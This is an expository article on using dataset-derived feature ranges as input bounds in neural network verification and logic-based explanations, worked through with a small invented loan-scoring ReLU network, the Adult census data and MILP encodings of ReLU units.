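# Dataset-derived feature ranges as input bounds in explaining and verifying neural networks

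## Networks, input domains and provable explanations

In the formal analysis of neural networks, a feature range is the interval within which the analyst assumes an input feature lies. Software that proves facts about a network usually needs a range for every feature, and its proofs hold only for inputs inside those ranges. Some ranges are certain, such as that of a pixel's brightness in a given image format. Nobody can name exact limits for a person's age or income, so analysts often use a dataset range, which runs from the feature's smallest to its largest value in a dataset.

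Two lines of research depend on these intervals. In neural network verification, researchers try to prove that a network meets some requirement on every input in a given set. In formal explainability, they try to find which features settle the network's output for one particular input, and to prove that they do. Better-known programs such as LIME and SHAP instead estimate how much each feature matters, without guarantees. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions an estimated explanation that was consistent with both a declined bank loan application and an approved one.

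### A ReLU network and its box of inputs

A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of units. Each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) adds a constant, the bias, to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values to get its pre-activation. It then applies an activation function, which in the networks considered here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). ReLU leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and turns any other into zero. The output layer takes one more weighted sum. A classifier with several classes has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output, while a yes-or-no classifier can use the sign of a single score. Many classifiers then convert their outputs into probabilities with a softmax function, but *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) omits this step from its proofs because it never changes which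 output is largest.

ReLU is convenient for proofs because it consists of two linear pieces. Fixing which piece each hidden unit is on makes the whole network a linear function.

The following loan network is an invention, small enough to check by hand, and it will carry the worked examples from here on. A lender scores applicants on two features, age *a* in years and income *m* in thousands:

h1 = ReLU(m − 0.5a)

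h2 = ReLU(a − 95)

score = h1 − 2·h2 − 10

A positive score means approval. The first hidden unit raises the score by the amount that income exceeds half the applicant's age. The second takes effect only above the age of 95, where it lowers the score by two points for each additional year. For an applicant aged 40 with an income of 60, the pre-activations are 60 − 20 = 40 and 40 − 95 = −55. So h1 is 40, h2 is 0, the score is 40 − 0 − 10 = 30, and the lender approves the loan.

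Any proof about this network needs a defined set of inputs that it covers, called the input domain. The simplest domain is a box, which has one range per feature and includes every combination of values within those ranges. With two features, a box is a rectangle. Queiroz and colleagues define their domains this way and give two example ranges, 0.5 to 2.1 metres for a person's height and 0 to 255 for a pixel's intensity. A standard greyscale file cannot hold a value outside the pixel range, but some people are taller than 2.1 metres.

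The loan network will have two boxes, one for the dataset ranges and one for the wide ranges. Suppose the applicants in the lender's records were aged 17 to 90 and had incomes from 10 to 100. These are the dataset ranges. The wide ranges are meant to cover more or less anyone who could apply.

| | Age *a* (years) | Income *m* (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset ranges | 17 to 90 | 10 to 100 |
| Wide ranges | 0 to 120 | 0 to 500 |

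Work on image classifiers often uses a different domain, a small neighbourhood of one input. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, describe the usual version, in which each pixel may differ from its value in the image by at most a small amount ε. This domain is also a box, but it is tiny, centred on the image, and does not depend on the extremes of a dataset. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, contrast this newer practice with the classic setting, where a feature outside the explanation may take any possible value. Dataset ranges belong to the classic setting. A solver needs a definite range for "any possible value", and the minimum and maximum of a column of data provide one that is easy to compute.

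### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a network f, an input domain D and a property P of the output. A verifier checks whether f(x) satisfies P for every x in D, including inputs that have never been tested. If P does not hold throughout D, there is at least one counterexample, an input in D whose output violates P.

The lender might want to know whether every applicant with an income of 70 or more gets a positive score. This question is incomplete without an age range, because the answer for ages 17 to 90 could differ from the answer for ages 0 to 120.

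Bassan and colleagues state the query the other way round, which is closer to how the software works. The user supplies a condition on the input and a description of *unsafe* outputs, and the verifier searches for an input that meets the condition and produces an unsafe output. If none exists, the network passes. For ReLU networks with linear conditions, a solver can settle this exactly, given enough time. However, the problem is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case.

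### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

Take an input v (the applicant of 40 with an income of 60, say) and let c be the network's prediction for it. A sufficient explanation is a set S of features such that

for every x in D: if x agrees with v on all the features in S, then f(x) = c,

and such that no feature can leave S without making the statement false. In the literature this is an abductive explanation, or AXp. A set that meets the displayed condition but may contain features to spare is, in Marques-Silva's terms, a weak one. Queiroz and colleagues illustrate the idea with a credit applicant who is 30 years old and employed, with an income of 5,000 and a good loan history. If employment and loan history form a sufficient explanation of the approval, then any applicant with those two values gets approval whatever the income and age. "Whatever" here means whatever within D.

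A contrastive explanation is a set Y of features such that

there is an x in D that agrees with v on all the features *outside* Y, and f(x) ≠ c,

and again Y has no feature to spare. It picks out features whose values could change so that the prediction changes with them, while everything else about the applicant stays put. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, tie the two notions to two questions that a loan applicant might ask, "Why did I get the loan?" and "Why didn't I get the loan?" To a refused applicant the second is usually of more interest, since its answer doubles as advice.

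The domain appears in both definitions, after "for every" in the first and "there is" in the second. An explanation of a prediction therefore depends on the domain as well as on the network and the applicant. Boumazouza and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining an explanation relative to a triple of input, domain and property. A larger D makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier. The loan network will later illustrate the consequences.

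Every sufficient explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation over the same domain. Suppose a sufficient explanation S and a contrastive explanation Y had no feature in common. By the definition of Y, some input in D agrees with v everywhere outside Y but has a different prediction. That input agrees with v on all of S, so its prediction must be c, which is a contradiction. Ignatiev and colleagues prove the stronger result that the sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, and that the same holds with the roles exchanged. A feature that appears in no sufficient explanation therefore appears in no contrastive one either. An error in the domain can affect both kinds of explanation, so a "why not" answer over the same ranges is not an independent check on a "why" answer.

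### Proof by failing to find a counterexample

To show that S is sufficient, a program must prove that the network predicts c for every input in D that agrees with v on S. With real-valued features there are infinitely many such inputs, so the program cannot test them all. Instead, it can encode the network, the domain D and the fixed values of the features in S as constraints, then check whether these entail the prediction, that is, whether every assignment of numbers that satisfies the constraints also yields c.

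Constraints entail a prediction c if every assignment that satisfies them yields c. This is equivalent to the constraints being unsatisfiable when combined with the condition that the prediction differs from c, which is a form that solvers handle well. The program therefore adds this condition to the constraints and runs a solver. Any solution the solver finds contains a concrete counterexample. If the solver establishes that no solution exists, the entailment is proved.

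Here is the query for the loan network that corresponds to fixing the age of the 40-year-old applicant and freeing the income, over the dataset ranges:

- a = 40
- 17 ≤ a ≤ 90 and 10 ≤ m ≤ 100
- h1 = ReLU(m − 0.5a) and h2 = ReLU(a − 95)
- score = h1 − 2·h2 − 10
- score ≤ 0

Age alone guarantees approval if and only if no numbers satisfy all of these lines at once. With more than two classes, the last line instead requires that at least one other class have an output at least as large as the output for c. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers are a common tool for such queries. They handle linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables record which piece of its ReLU each hidden unit is on.

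### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) showed in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* how to use queries of this form to compute sufficient explanations for neural networks. Their procedure, the deletion algorithm, runs as follows.

1. Fix every feature at its value in v. The full set is trivially sufficient.
2. Free one feature, so that it may take any value in its range.
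3. Ask the solver whether any input in D that agrees with v on the features still fixed has a different prediction.
4. If there is such an input, fix the feature again and keep it. If there is none, leave the feature free for good.
5. Go on to the next feature until each has had one turn.

Deletion-based methods are older than their use on neural networks. Boumazouza and colleagues credit them to Chinneck and Dravnieks in 1991, and Marques-Silva traces the algorithm back to work by Valiant.

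Marques-Silva gives an example network small enough to work through the procedure by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single hidden unit with pre-activation x1 + x2 − 0.5, and it predicts class 1 when the unit's output is positive. For the input (1, 0), the pre-activation is 0.5, so the prediction is 1. Freeing x1 first allows the input (0, 0), which has pre-activation −0.5 and changes the prediction to 0, so x1 must stay fixed. If x2 is then freed with x1 held at 1, the pre-activation is either 0.5 or 1.5. Both are positive, so x2 can stay free, and the sufficient explanation is x1 = 1.

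One pass over the features is enough to find a set with no unnecessary ones. The algorithm keeps a feature fixed only after finding a counterexample when that feature is free to vary. Later steps free more features and never fix new ones, so the counterexample remains possible and the feature is still necessary in the final set. For the same reason, a test for unnecessary features only has to remove them one at a time.

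Testing each feature separately against the full input and then freeing all those that pass would be a mistake, because two features may be irrelevant individually but critical together, as Boumazouza and colleagues warn. On the input (1, 1), Marques-Silva's network still predicts 1 if either x1 or x2 alone is freed, because the other feature keeps the pre-activation high enough. If both are freed, the input (0, 0) becomes possible and the prediction can change. The deletion algorithm avoids this error because each query takes account of the features already freed.

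The drawback is that the explanation depends on the order in which the features are freed. On (1, 1), starting with x1 leaves x2 as the explanation, and starting with x2 leaves x1, though both explanations are correct. In 2019 experiments on handwritten digits, Ignatiev and colleagues freed pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right and got explanations that consisted of the lower part of the image. They conceded that these explanations, though logically correct, gave a reader little idea of why the network had recognised the digit. As a remedy they proposed, among other orders, freeing the pixels far from the centre first.

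Even when no feature can be removed from an explanation, a different explanation may be smaller. Finding the smallest can take exponentially many solver calls, while the deletion algorithm needs only one per feature, and the reduction in size is often slight. On a breast-cancer dataset with nine features, the average size fell from 5.15 features to 4.86. On three of the twelve datasets in the same comparison, the search for smallest explanations did not finish within its half-hour limit.

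Even one solver call per feature can take a long time. The 2019 networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, and a MILP solver averaged less than a second per explanation on tabular data with 9 to 32 features, but about 53 seconds on digit images with 784 pixels. Adding layers increases the time even more. When Queiroz and colleagues ran the standard procedure on networks with 16 units per layer, the total explanation time for one 14-feature dataset rose from 32 seconds with two hidden layers to 150 seconds with three and 6,156 seconds with four. Boumazouza and colleagues replace the exact solver with a faster approximation that may keep a feature fixed unnecessarily but never frees one that the prediction needs. Tight feature ranges also help reduce computation time, which is a good part of their appeal.

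The constraints for the loan network include both the weights and the input ranges, and the solver treats both as given. Anyone with the network's file can check the weights, but "17 ≤ a ≤ 90" is a claim about the people who will apply for loans, and the evidence for it is that nobody in the records was younger or older. A 93-year-old applicant would make the claim false, even if the network stayed the same. The proof would still be sound, but it would not cover that applicant.

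## Where the lower and upper bounds come from

The bounds in the loan query's line "17 ≤ a ≤ 90" come only from the extremes of the lender's past records. Other bounds have better support because they follow from the way a computer stores a feature, a rule about who may use the system, or knowledge of the physical world or of human populations.

### Four origins of a bound

A bound that comes from the encoding holds as long as the format stays the same. An eight-bit greyscale pixel takes integer values from 0 to 255, and a yes-or-no feature is either 0 or 1. Categorical features usually enter a network through one-hot encoding, which replaces a feature with k categories by k features, one equal to 1 and the rest 0. In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), a table of census records often used as a benchmark, the type of employment has eight categories and so becomes eight features.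 Each lies between 0 and 1, but a box made of these ranges also contains inputs that represent a person with two types of employment at once.

Even here the data can set a limit, because the list of categories may come from the dataset. Adult has 41 entries for native country, but none for Brazil or Nigeria. A network that uses this list has no feature for a Brazilian applicant, so the software must either reject the application or set all 41 features to 0, which no listed country produces.

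A rule of use holds only if somebody enforces it. If the lender requires applicants to be at least 18, and its software rejects anyone younger, then 18 is a safe lower bound whatever the records contain. The records in the loan example start at 17, so the lender must once have had a minimum age below 18 or failed to enforce the one it had.

Some bounds based on physical and demographic knowledge are firmer than others. A week has 168 hours, so nobody can work more than that. Limits on age are much less certain. Jeanne Calment died in 1997 at 122, which is outside the loan network's wide range of 0 to 120.

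Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025), in *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, use height as an example and give it the same range as Queiroz and colleagues, 0.5 to 2.1 metres. The range only illustrates notation in both papers, so none of their results depend on it. The upper bound is too low for the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, who was 2.72 metres tall. The lower bound holds for adults, since the shortest on record, Chandra Bahadur Dangi, measured just under 0.55 metres. The range would therefore suit most adult patients of a clinic, but it would exclude many babies in a maternity ward, because newborns are about half a metre long and many are shorter.

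A feature range computed from a dataset always holds for the rows in that dataset, but it is only a prediction about other inputs. It is convenient because an analyst can compute it without knowing what the feature means.

### Min-max scaling

Dataset ranges are easy to overlook because of a routine step in preparing data. Networks tend to train better when their features have similar sizes, so programmers often apply min-max scaling, which replaces each value x by

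x′ = (x − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the smallest and largest values of that feature in the data. The smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.

For the loan data, the scaled age is a′ = (a − 17)/73 and the scaled income is m′ = (m − 10)/90. The applicant aged 40 with an income of 60 becomes roughly (0.32, 0.56). Substituting the scaled features into the network gives

h1 = ReLU(90m′ − 36.5a′ + 1.5)

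h2 = ReLU(73a′ − 78)

score = h1 − 2·h2 − 10

This is the same network in different units. For the same applicant, h1 is still 50 − 11.5 + 1.5 = 40. The input domain is now 0 ≤ a′ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ m′ ≤ 1. The numbers 17, 90, 10 and 100 no longer appear in it, and someone who has only the scaled network cannot work them out.

The interval from 0 to 1 is a natural limit for some inputs. Dividing a pixel's brightness by 255 gives a value between 0 and 1 for every image in that format. A scaled age can fall outside the interval. For a 93-year-old applicant, a′ = 76/73, or about 1.04. The wide ranges, from −0.23 to 1.41 for age and from −0.11 to 5.44 for income, are the more cautious choice, although a reader could easily take them for a mistake.

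Carvalho and colleagues left integer features in their original units when they prepared 12 datasets of 156 to 691 rows. They scaled the continuous features to the interval from 0 to 1 and one-hot encoded the categorical ones. They argue that scaling the integer features would make them continuous, which could compromise the method's formal guarantees. They knew of no earlier work that had taken this precaution.

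For example, when age is recorded in whole years, scaling turns the 74 possible ages from 17 to 90 into 74 evenly spaced fractions. A solver given only the bounds 0 ≤ a′ ≤ 1 will also search the values between these fractions. If a network's score is positive at every whole age but negative at 40.5, the solver will report a counterexample even though the network approves every applicant the form can describe.

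This error does not make a sufficient explanation false, because the solver has checked all the real ages as well as the impossible ones. But the explanation may include an unnecessary feature, and a contrastive explanation may depend on an age that nobody can enter. Keeping the original units removes the problem only if the analyst also declares the variable a whole number, but Carvalho and colleagues' formal definitions describe every feature as real-valued. The analyst can also avoid the error with scaled values by adding a whole-number variable k between 0 and 73 and requiring a′ = k/73. Original units, however, let a reader see the range and question it.

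In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) took the more common approach. They removed all categorical data from their 12 datasets and scaled every remaining feature to the interval from 0 to 1, which they describe as standard procedure. One dataset, on diabetes among Pima women, includes each patient's number of pregnancies, so the solver could assign a patient a fractional value such as 3.5.

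They trained each model on 25% of the rows and computed explanations for the other 75%. They kept the training share small because they were interested in explaining the trained models, and a larger test set allowed a fuller comparison of methods. With this split, it matters which rows supplied the minimum and maximum used for scaling. Neither they nor Carvalho and colleagues, who explained every row in each dataset, report this.

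If the bounds came from all the rows, every explained row lies within them, and the experiment could not have shown the ranges to be too narrow. If they came from only the training rows, some explained rows may lie outside them. In that case, the row with the largest value of a feature has roughly a three in four chance of being among the rows that Rocha Filho and colleagues explained, and if it is, its scaled value would be above 1. A published "domain of [0, 1]" could come from either procedure.

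The same group also tested their explanations on artificial rows. They made 100 from each real row by changing every scaled value by up to 0.1 in most datasets. They describe no step that keeps the results between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.95 can become 1.05. The size of the change in original units also depends on each feature's extremes. In the loan data, 0.1 would mean 7.3 years of age and 9,000 in income.

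### The ranges in the Adult census data

The Adult dataset shows how extreme values can arise in real data. It has 48,842 rows, each describing one person, and 14 features. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it in 1996 for benchmarking learning algorithms. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found in *Retiring Adult* that more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used it.

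The UCI Machine Learning Repository documents how Becker selected the records. To get "reasonably clean" data, he kept people whose age was above 16, whose adjusted gross income was above 100 dollars, whose survey weight was above 1 and who worked more than 0 hours a week. The documentation contains no minimum or maximum for any feature. It does not even settle whether age is a whole number, since one table lists it as an integer and another list has it as continuous. Anyone who wants feature ranges has to compute them from the file, with these results:

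| Feature | Range in the file | Source of the lower bound | Likely source of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 17 to 90 | Becker's filter | A top-code |
| Hours worked per week | 1 to 99 | Becker's filter | A two-digit field |
| Capital gain (dollars) | 0 to 99,999 | Zero means no gain | A top-code |

Age has the same range here as in the loan example. The minimum is 17 because Becker wrote "above 16" in his selection rule. The survey's labour-force questions covered people from the age of 16, so his rule excluded working 16-year-olds. The minimum of one hour a week also comes from his selection rule.

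The upper bounds for age and capital gain appear to come from top-coding, in which a statistical agency replaces all values above some threshold with a single code, usually so that nobody can identify an unusually old or rich respondent. Several dozen people in the file are exactly 90, only a handful are between 85 and 89, and nobody is older than 90. Real populations do not cluster at one age like that. The pattern is even clearer for capital gain, where more than a hundred people have a gain of exactly 99,999 dollars and the next largest value is 41,310. The UCI documentation does not mention top-coding, so these patterns are the only evidence for it.

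If the survey records every age of 90 or above as 90, a respondent aged 93 appears in the data as 90, but the same person's loan application would give the age as 93. A range of 17 to 90 would then cover every respondent as the survey recorded them and still exclude some of the same people when they apply for a loan.

The maximum of 99 hours a week probably exists because the value was recorded in two digits. The physical limit is 168 hours.

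Such guesses are hard to check against the original survey. The UCI page attributes the data to the "1994 Census database", which does not identify any one product of the Census Bureau, so for twenty-five years users could not easily look up where the ranges came from. Ding and colleagues traced the data to a 1994 supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, by matching Adult's columns one by one against more than 400 candidate variables.

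One of the 14 features is a survey weight, which the Census Bureau uses to make the sample match the population. It does not describe the person. According to the notes to Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*, a copy of the same data, the Bureau adjusts the weights to agree with independent population estimates. A program can compute a minimum and maximum for the weight as for any other column, but a new loan applicant has no survey weight, so no range for this feature applies to them.

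Ding and colleagues built five newer prediction tasks from a larger survey, the American Community Survey, and set different age limits for different tasks. The income task includes people above 16, the public health insurance task includes people under 65, and the employment task covers ages 16 to 90. The task of predicting whether someone moved house in the past year covers only ages 18 to 35. Over 90% of the general population had stayed at the same address, which made the prediction too easy, so the researchers restricted the task to an age group that moves more often. An analyst who took the age range from that dataset would be assuming that nobody is older than 35, although the limit was set to make the benchmark harder.

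Their income task also requires an income of at least 100 dollars. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) lists total incomes from 104 to 1,423,000 dollars among the 1,664,500 people in its 2018 data. The minimum is just above the 100-dollar cutoff. Many Americans earned more than the maximum in 2018, but even a sample this large does not include their true incomes.

### Outliers, percentile ranges and margins

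Each end of a dataset range can depend on a single row. Suppose a clerk at the lender types one applicant's age as 400 instead of 40. The range becomes 17 to 400. After min-max scaling, a real 40-year-old moves from 0.32 to 0.06, and all the genuine applicants lie between 0 and 0.19. The rest of the range consists mostly of ages that no human has reached, but the solver still has to cover them all, which can add features to an explanation. Adding correct records does not fix the error, because extra rows can widen a dataset range but never narrow it.

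Codes for missing values have the same effect and are harder to notice. In the Pima diabetes data, some patients have a blood pressure of 0 and a body mass index of 0, which stand for measurements that nobody took. Rocha Filho and colleagues used this dataset and describe no step that replaces these zeros. Without such a step, a scaled blood pressure of 0 corresponds to an actual blood pressure of 0, which is impossible in a living patient.

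Capital gain in the Adult dataset is a milder case. Its maximum is 99,999, which is probably a code rather than an actual gain. The next largest value, 41,310, scales to 0.41, so more than half of the range is empty apart from its endpoint.

A percentile range avoids this dependence on single rows. The analyst sorts the values and, for example, puts the lower bound at the 1st percentile and the upper bound at the 99th, so that about 98% of the rows fall in between. A different remedy is to keep the dataset range and add a margin at each end, such as 10% of its width, in case future inputs go slightly beyond the old ones. Suppose that the 1st and 99th percentiles of age in the lender's records are 20 and 78. The three methods then compare as follows:

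| Method | Age range from correct records | Age range after one entry of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset range | 17 to 90 | 17 to 400 |
| Dataset range with 10% margins | 9.7 to 97.3 | −21.3 to 438.3 |
| 1st to 99th percentile | 20 to 78 | about 20 to 78 |

The margins bring the 93-year-old applicant, whom the dataset range excluded, into the domain. They also admit ten-year-olds, and after the typing error they admit negative ages, because the margin grows with the width of the range. The error barely changes the percentile range, but that range excludes some genuine applicants by design, and the exclusions add up over many features. If each of 20 independent features excludes 2% of the rows, only 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the rows lie inside the box, so about a third of the lender's past customers would fall outside the domain of every proof.

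Both methods also require choosing a number that the data cannot determine, such as a margin of 5% or 10%, or a cut-off at the 95th or 99th percentile.

Often, fewer of the bounds need to come from the data. The lender could take a minimum age of 18 from its own rules and a maximum of 125 from what demographers know about human lifespans, and it could set the minimum income at 0 by having its application form refuse negative values. Only the maximum income remains, and because no rule or physical limit sets it, somebody could earn more than any value the lender chooses.

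## How input ranges become bounds on hidden units

A MILP solver needs limits on input features such as age and income, and it also uses the lowest and highest pre-activation each hidden unit can have. These two values determine whether the unit can switch between its two linear pieces, and they can appear as constants in the constraints that describe it. Analysis software calculates them from the feature ranges, one layer at a time.

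### Interval propagation

Take a pre-activation z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, in which each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. A term with a positive weight is largest when xᵢ = uᵢ, and a term with a negative weight is largest when xᵢ = lᵢ. The upper bound on z is therefore

b + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over the positive weights) + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over the negative weights),

and exchanging lᵢ and uᵢ gives the lower bound.

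ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so if z lies between l and u, the unit's output lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). These output intervals become the input ranges of the next layer, where the same two steps apply. This procedure, called interval propagation, takes about as much arithmetic as running the network on a few inputs.

In the loan network, the first pre-activation is m − 0.5a. It is lowest for the lowest income and the highest age, which over the dataset ranges gives 10 − 45 = −35. It is highest for the highest income and the lowest age, which gives 100 − 8.5 = 91.5. The other bounds follow in the same way:

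| | Dataset ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation of h1, m − 0.5a | −35 to 91.5 | −60 to 500 |
| Pre-activation of h2, a − 95 | −78 to −5 | −95 to 25 |
| Output h1 | 0 to 91.5 | 0 to 500 |
| Output h2 | 0 | 0 to 25 |
| Score | −10 to 81.5 | −60 to 490 |

Over the dataset ranges, the second unit is always off, so the software can delete it and treat the score as h1 − 10. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call a unit stable when its bounds prove that it stays on one linear piece. The output is always zero if the upper bound is at most 0, and it always equals the pre-activation if the lower bound is at least 0. In either case, the solver no longer has to consider both pieces.

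Over the wide ranges, the second unit switches on for anyone older than 95, so it has to stay in the proof. Whether it can be removed depends only on the maximum age, which must be 95 or lower.

In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) also start from bounds on the inputs and suggest the dataset as a source for them. They call the assumption valid because real features such as age and income have bounds, but those bounds need not be the extremes of the data. For the second loan unit, raising the maximum age from 90 to 120 changes the result.

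### Why intervals become loose

Interval propagation over a box gives exact bounds for the first hidden layer, because for each unit some input in the box sets every feature to its worst value at once. For example, an applicant aged 90 with an income of 10 produces the pre-activation of −35. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use no slower method for that layer.

In later layers, the inputs to a unit are the outputs of other units, and these all depend on the same features. They may be unable to reach their extremes together. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, give an example with two features, x1 between 0 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5:

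p = ReLU(x1 + x2)

q = ReLU(x1 − x2)

o1 = p + q

o2 = p − q

Interval propagation puts p between 0.2 and 1.2 and q between 0 and 0.5. Adding these intervals gives 0.2 to 1.7 for the output o1. But o1 can't reach 1.7, because p reaches 1.2 only when x2 is 0.5 and q reaches 0.5 only when x2 is 0.2. If x1 is larger than x2, then x2 cancels out of the sum and o1 = 2·x1, which is at most 1.4. Otherwise q is zero and o1 = x1 + x2, which is then at most 1. The true range of o1 is therefore 0.2 to 1.4.

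The loan score doesn't have this problem, even though it depends on two hidden units that share a feature. A higher age lowers h1 and raises h2, and both changes lower the score, so the same input produces both extremes. An applicant aged 120 with an income of 60 would get exactly −60. But trained networks usually have weights of mixed signs, and each layer starts from intervals that the previous layer has already made too wide. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the bounds quickly become loose with depth.

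### Exact bounds by optimisation

A solver can find the exact range of o1 by maximising and then minimising it, subject to constraints that describe the rest of the network. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, do this for every hidden unit, layer by layer from the input onwards. For each unit, they remove the other units in its layer and all later layers, then solve two MILP problems, one for each end of the range. They use the resulting bounds in the problems for the next layer. Units in the same layer don't depend on one another's results, so several computers can share the work.

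This takes much more computation than interval propagation. Every unit requires solving two optimisation problems, and the time for each can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units before it. However, the solver doesn't have to finish. While searching for a maximum, it keeps a proven upper limit on that maximum, which is a valid bound even if the solver stops early, although perhaps not the tightest one.

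### An encoding with bounds as constants

A solver for linear constraints can't use ReLU directly. Tjeng and colleagues give each undecided unit an extra on/off variable d, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For a unit with pre-activation z, output h and bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, they write:

- h ≥ z
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ u·d
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)
- d is 0 or 1

When d = 1, the fourth line becomes h ≤ z. Together with the first line, this gives h = z. The third line becomes h ≤ u, which excludes nothing because z never exceeds u. When d = 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0, which together with the second line gives h = 0. The fourth line becomes h ≤ z − l, which excludes nothing because z is never below l.

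For the first unit of the loan network over the dataset ranges, the first four lines are:

- h1 ≥ m − 0.5a
- h1 ≥ 0
- h1 ≤ 91.5·d1
- h1 ≤ m − 0.5a + 35·(1 − d1)

The applicant aged 40 with an income of 60 has m − 0.5a = 40, so the first line requires h1 to be at least 40. If d1 were 0, the third line would require h1 to be at most 0, which contradicts the first line. So d1 is 1, and the first and fourth lines together give h1 = 40. The only constraint on the second unit is h2 = 0.

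This encoding needs finite feature ranges because l and u must be numbers. If income had no upper limit, the first pre-activation would have none either, and "h1 ≤ ∞·d1" is not a linear constraint. An analyst could use an enormous number instead, but it must still exceed every pre-activation in the domain, and a needlessly large one slows the solver. The constraints also stop describing the network correctly for inputs outside the feature ranges.

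Carvalho and colleagues needed bounds on the outputs as well when they adapted this encoding to explanations. To express the condition that some other class matches or beats the predicted class c, they add for each other class j a variable qⱼ, which is 0 or 1, and the constraint

o_c − oⱼ ≤ (u_c − lⱼ)·(1 − qⱼ),

where u_c is the upper bound on o_c and lⱼ is the lower bound on oⱼ. They also require at least one qⱼ to be 1. For a qⱼ of 1, the constraint becomes o_c ≤ oⱼ, and for a qⱼ of 0 it holds automatically. In the example of Gomes and colleagues, with o1 as the predicted class, the constant is 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2.

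### An if-then encoding

Fischetti and Jo's encoding doesn't need l and u as constants. It splits the pre-activation into a positive part h and a negative part s:

- z = h − s
- h ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- if d = 1, then s ≤ 0
- if d = 0, then h ≤ 0
- d is 0 or 1

(Fischetti and Jo use 1 for off and 0 for on. The codes here are the other way round, to match the first encoding.)

An applicant aged 80 with an income of 20 has a first pre-activation of −20, so h is 0 and s is 20. Without the if-then lines, h = 5 and s = 25 would also satisfy the constraints, because adding the same amount to h and s leaves their difference unchanged.

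Fischetti and Jo allow the upper bounds on h and s to be infinite, so a user can state the problem without any bounds on the hidden units. Solving it is another matter. According to Fischetti and Jo, modern solvers convert the if-then lines into ordinary inequalities when they can calculate finite limits, and may otherwise handle them within the search. The converted lines are

h ≤ u·d and s ≤ −l·(1 − d).

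Since s = h − z, the second inequality is the same as h ≤ z − l·(1 − d), the fourth line of the other encoding. So with the same bounds, the two encodings describe a unit in almost the same way by the time the solver starts.

This may be why Carvalho and colleagues found so little difference in explanation time between the two encodings. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on each of 12 datasets and explained every row with both encodings. They had expected the Tjeng encoding to be faster because it has one variable and one constraint fewer per hidden unit, but the if-then encoding was faster on average on seven datasets, mostly by margins that were small compared with the variation between rows.

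The Tjeng encoding reduced the time needed to build the constraints, which includes finding the bounds with a MILP solver, on 11 of the 12 datasets. On a heart-disease dataset, for example, the time fell from 3.76 to 3.06 seconds. On the one dataset where it took longer, the time rose from 4.81 to 5.74 seconds.

Carvalho and colleagues also report a reduction of up to 16% in overall time, which matches their averages for building the constraints once and explaining one row. But software builds the constraints only once per network, and on the heart-disease data each explanation took 0.41 seconds with either encoding. Over 100 explanations, saving 0.7 seconds on building the constraints would reduce the total time by less than 2%.

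In a second experiment on voting records, the Tjeng encoding produced explanations 8% to 41% faster for networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, the times were again about the same.

### Linear relaxation and branching

Bounds affect the solver's speed because of how it handles on/off variables. The solver first lets each d take any value from 0 to 1, which gives a linear relaxation it can solve quickly. If the relaxed constraints have no solution, neither do the original ones, and the proof is complete. If there is a solution but some d is fractional, say 0.4, the solver may have to branch into one problem with d = 0 and another with d = 1. In the worst case, n undecided units lead to 2ⁿ combinations, or about a million for 20 units.

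How often the solver has to branch depends on how many false solutions the relaxation admits. For a single unit, a short calculation shows where they lie. The limit u·d rises with d, while the limit z − l·(1 − d) falls with it because l is negative. Both limits apply, so h can be largest where they are equal, at d = (z − l)/(u − l). The relaxed constraints therefore amount to

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

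On a graph of h against z, these three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU runs along the two lower sides, and it cannot produce any of the other points in the triangle. The base along the z-axis has length −l and the height is u, so the area is −l·u/2.

For the first loan unit, the triangle's area is 35 × 91.5/2, or about 1,601, over the dataset ranges. Over the wide ranges it is 60 × 500/2 = 15,000, more than nine times as large. The second unit has no triangle over the dataset ranges, but over the wide ranges it has one with an area of about 1,188.

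For an applicant aged 40 with an income of 20, the first pre-activation is 0 and the true score is −10. With bounds from the dataset ranges, the relaxed constraints allow h1 to be as high as 25.3, which gives a score of 15.3 and would mean approval. With bounds from the wide ranges, they allow a score of 43.6. A solver searching for applicants with positive scores has to branch to rule out such solutions.

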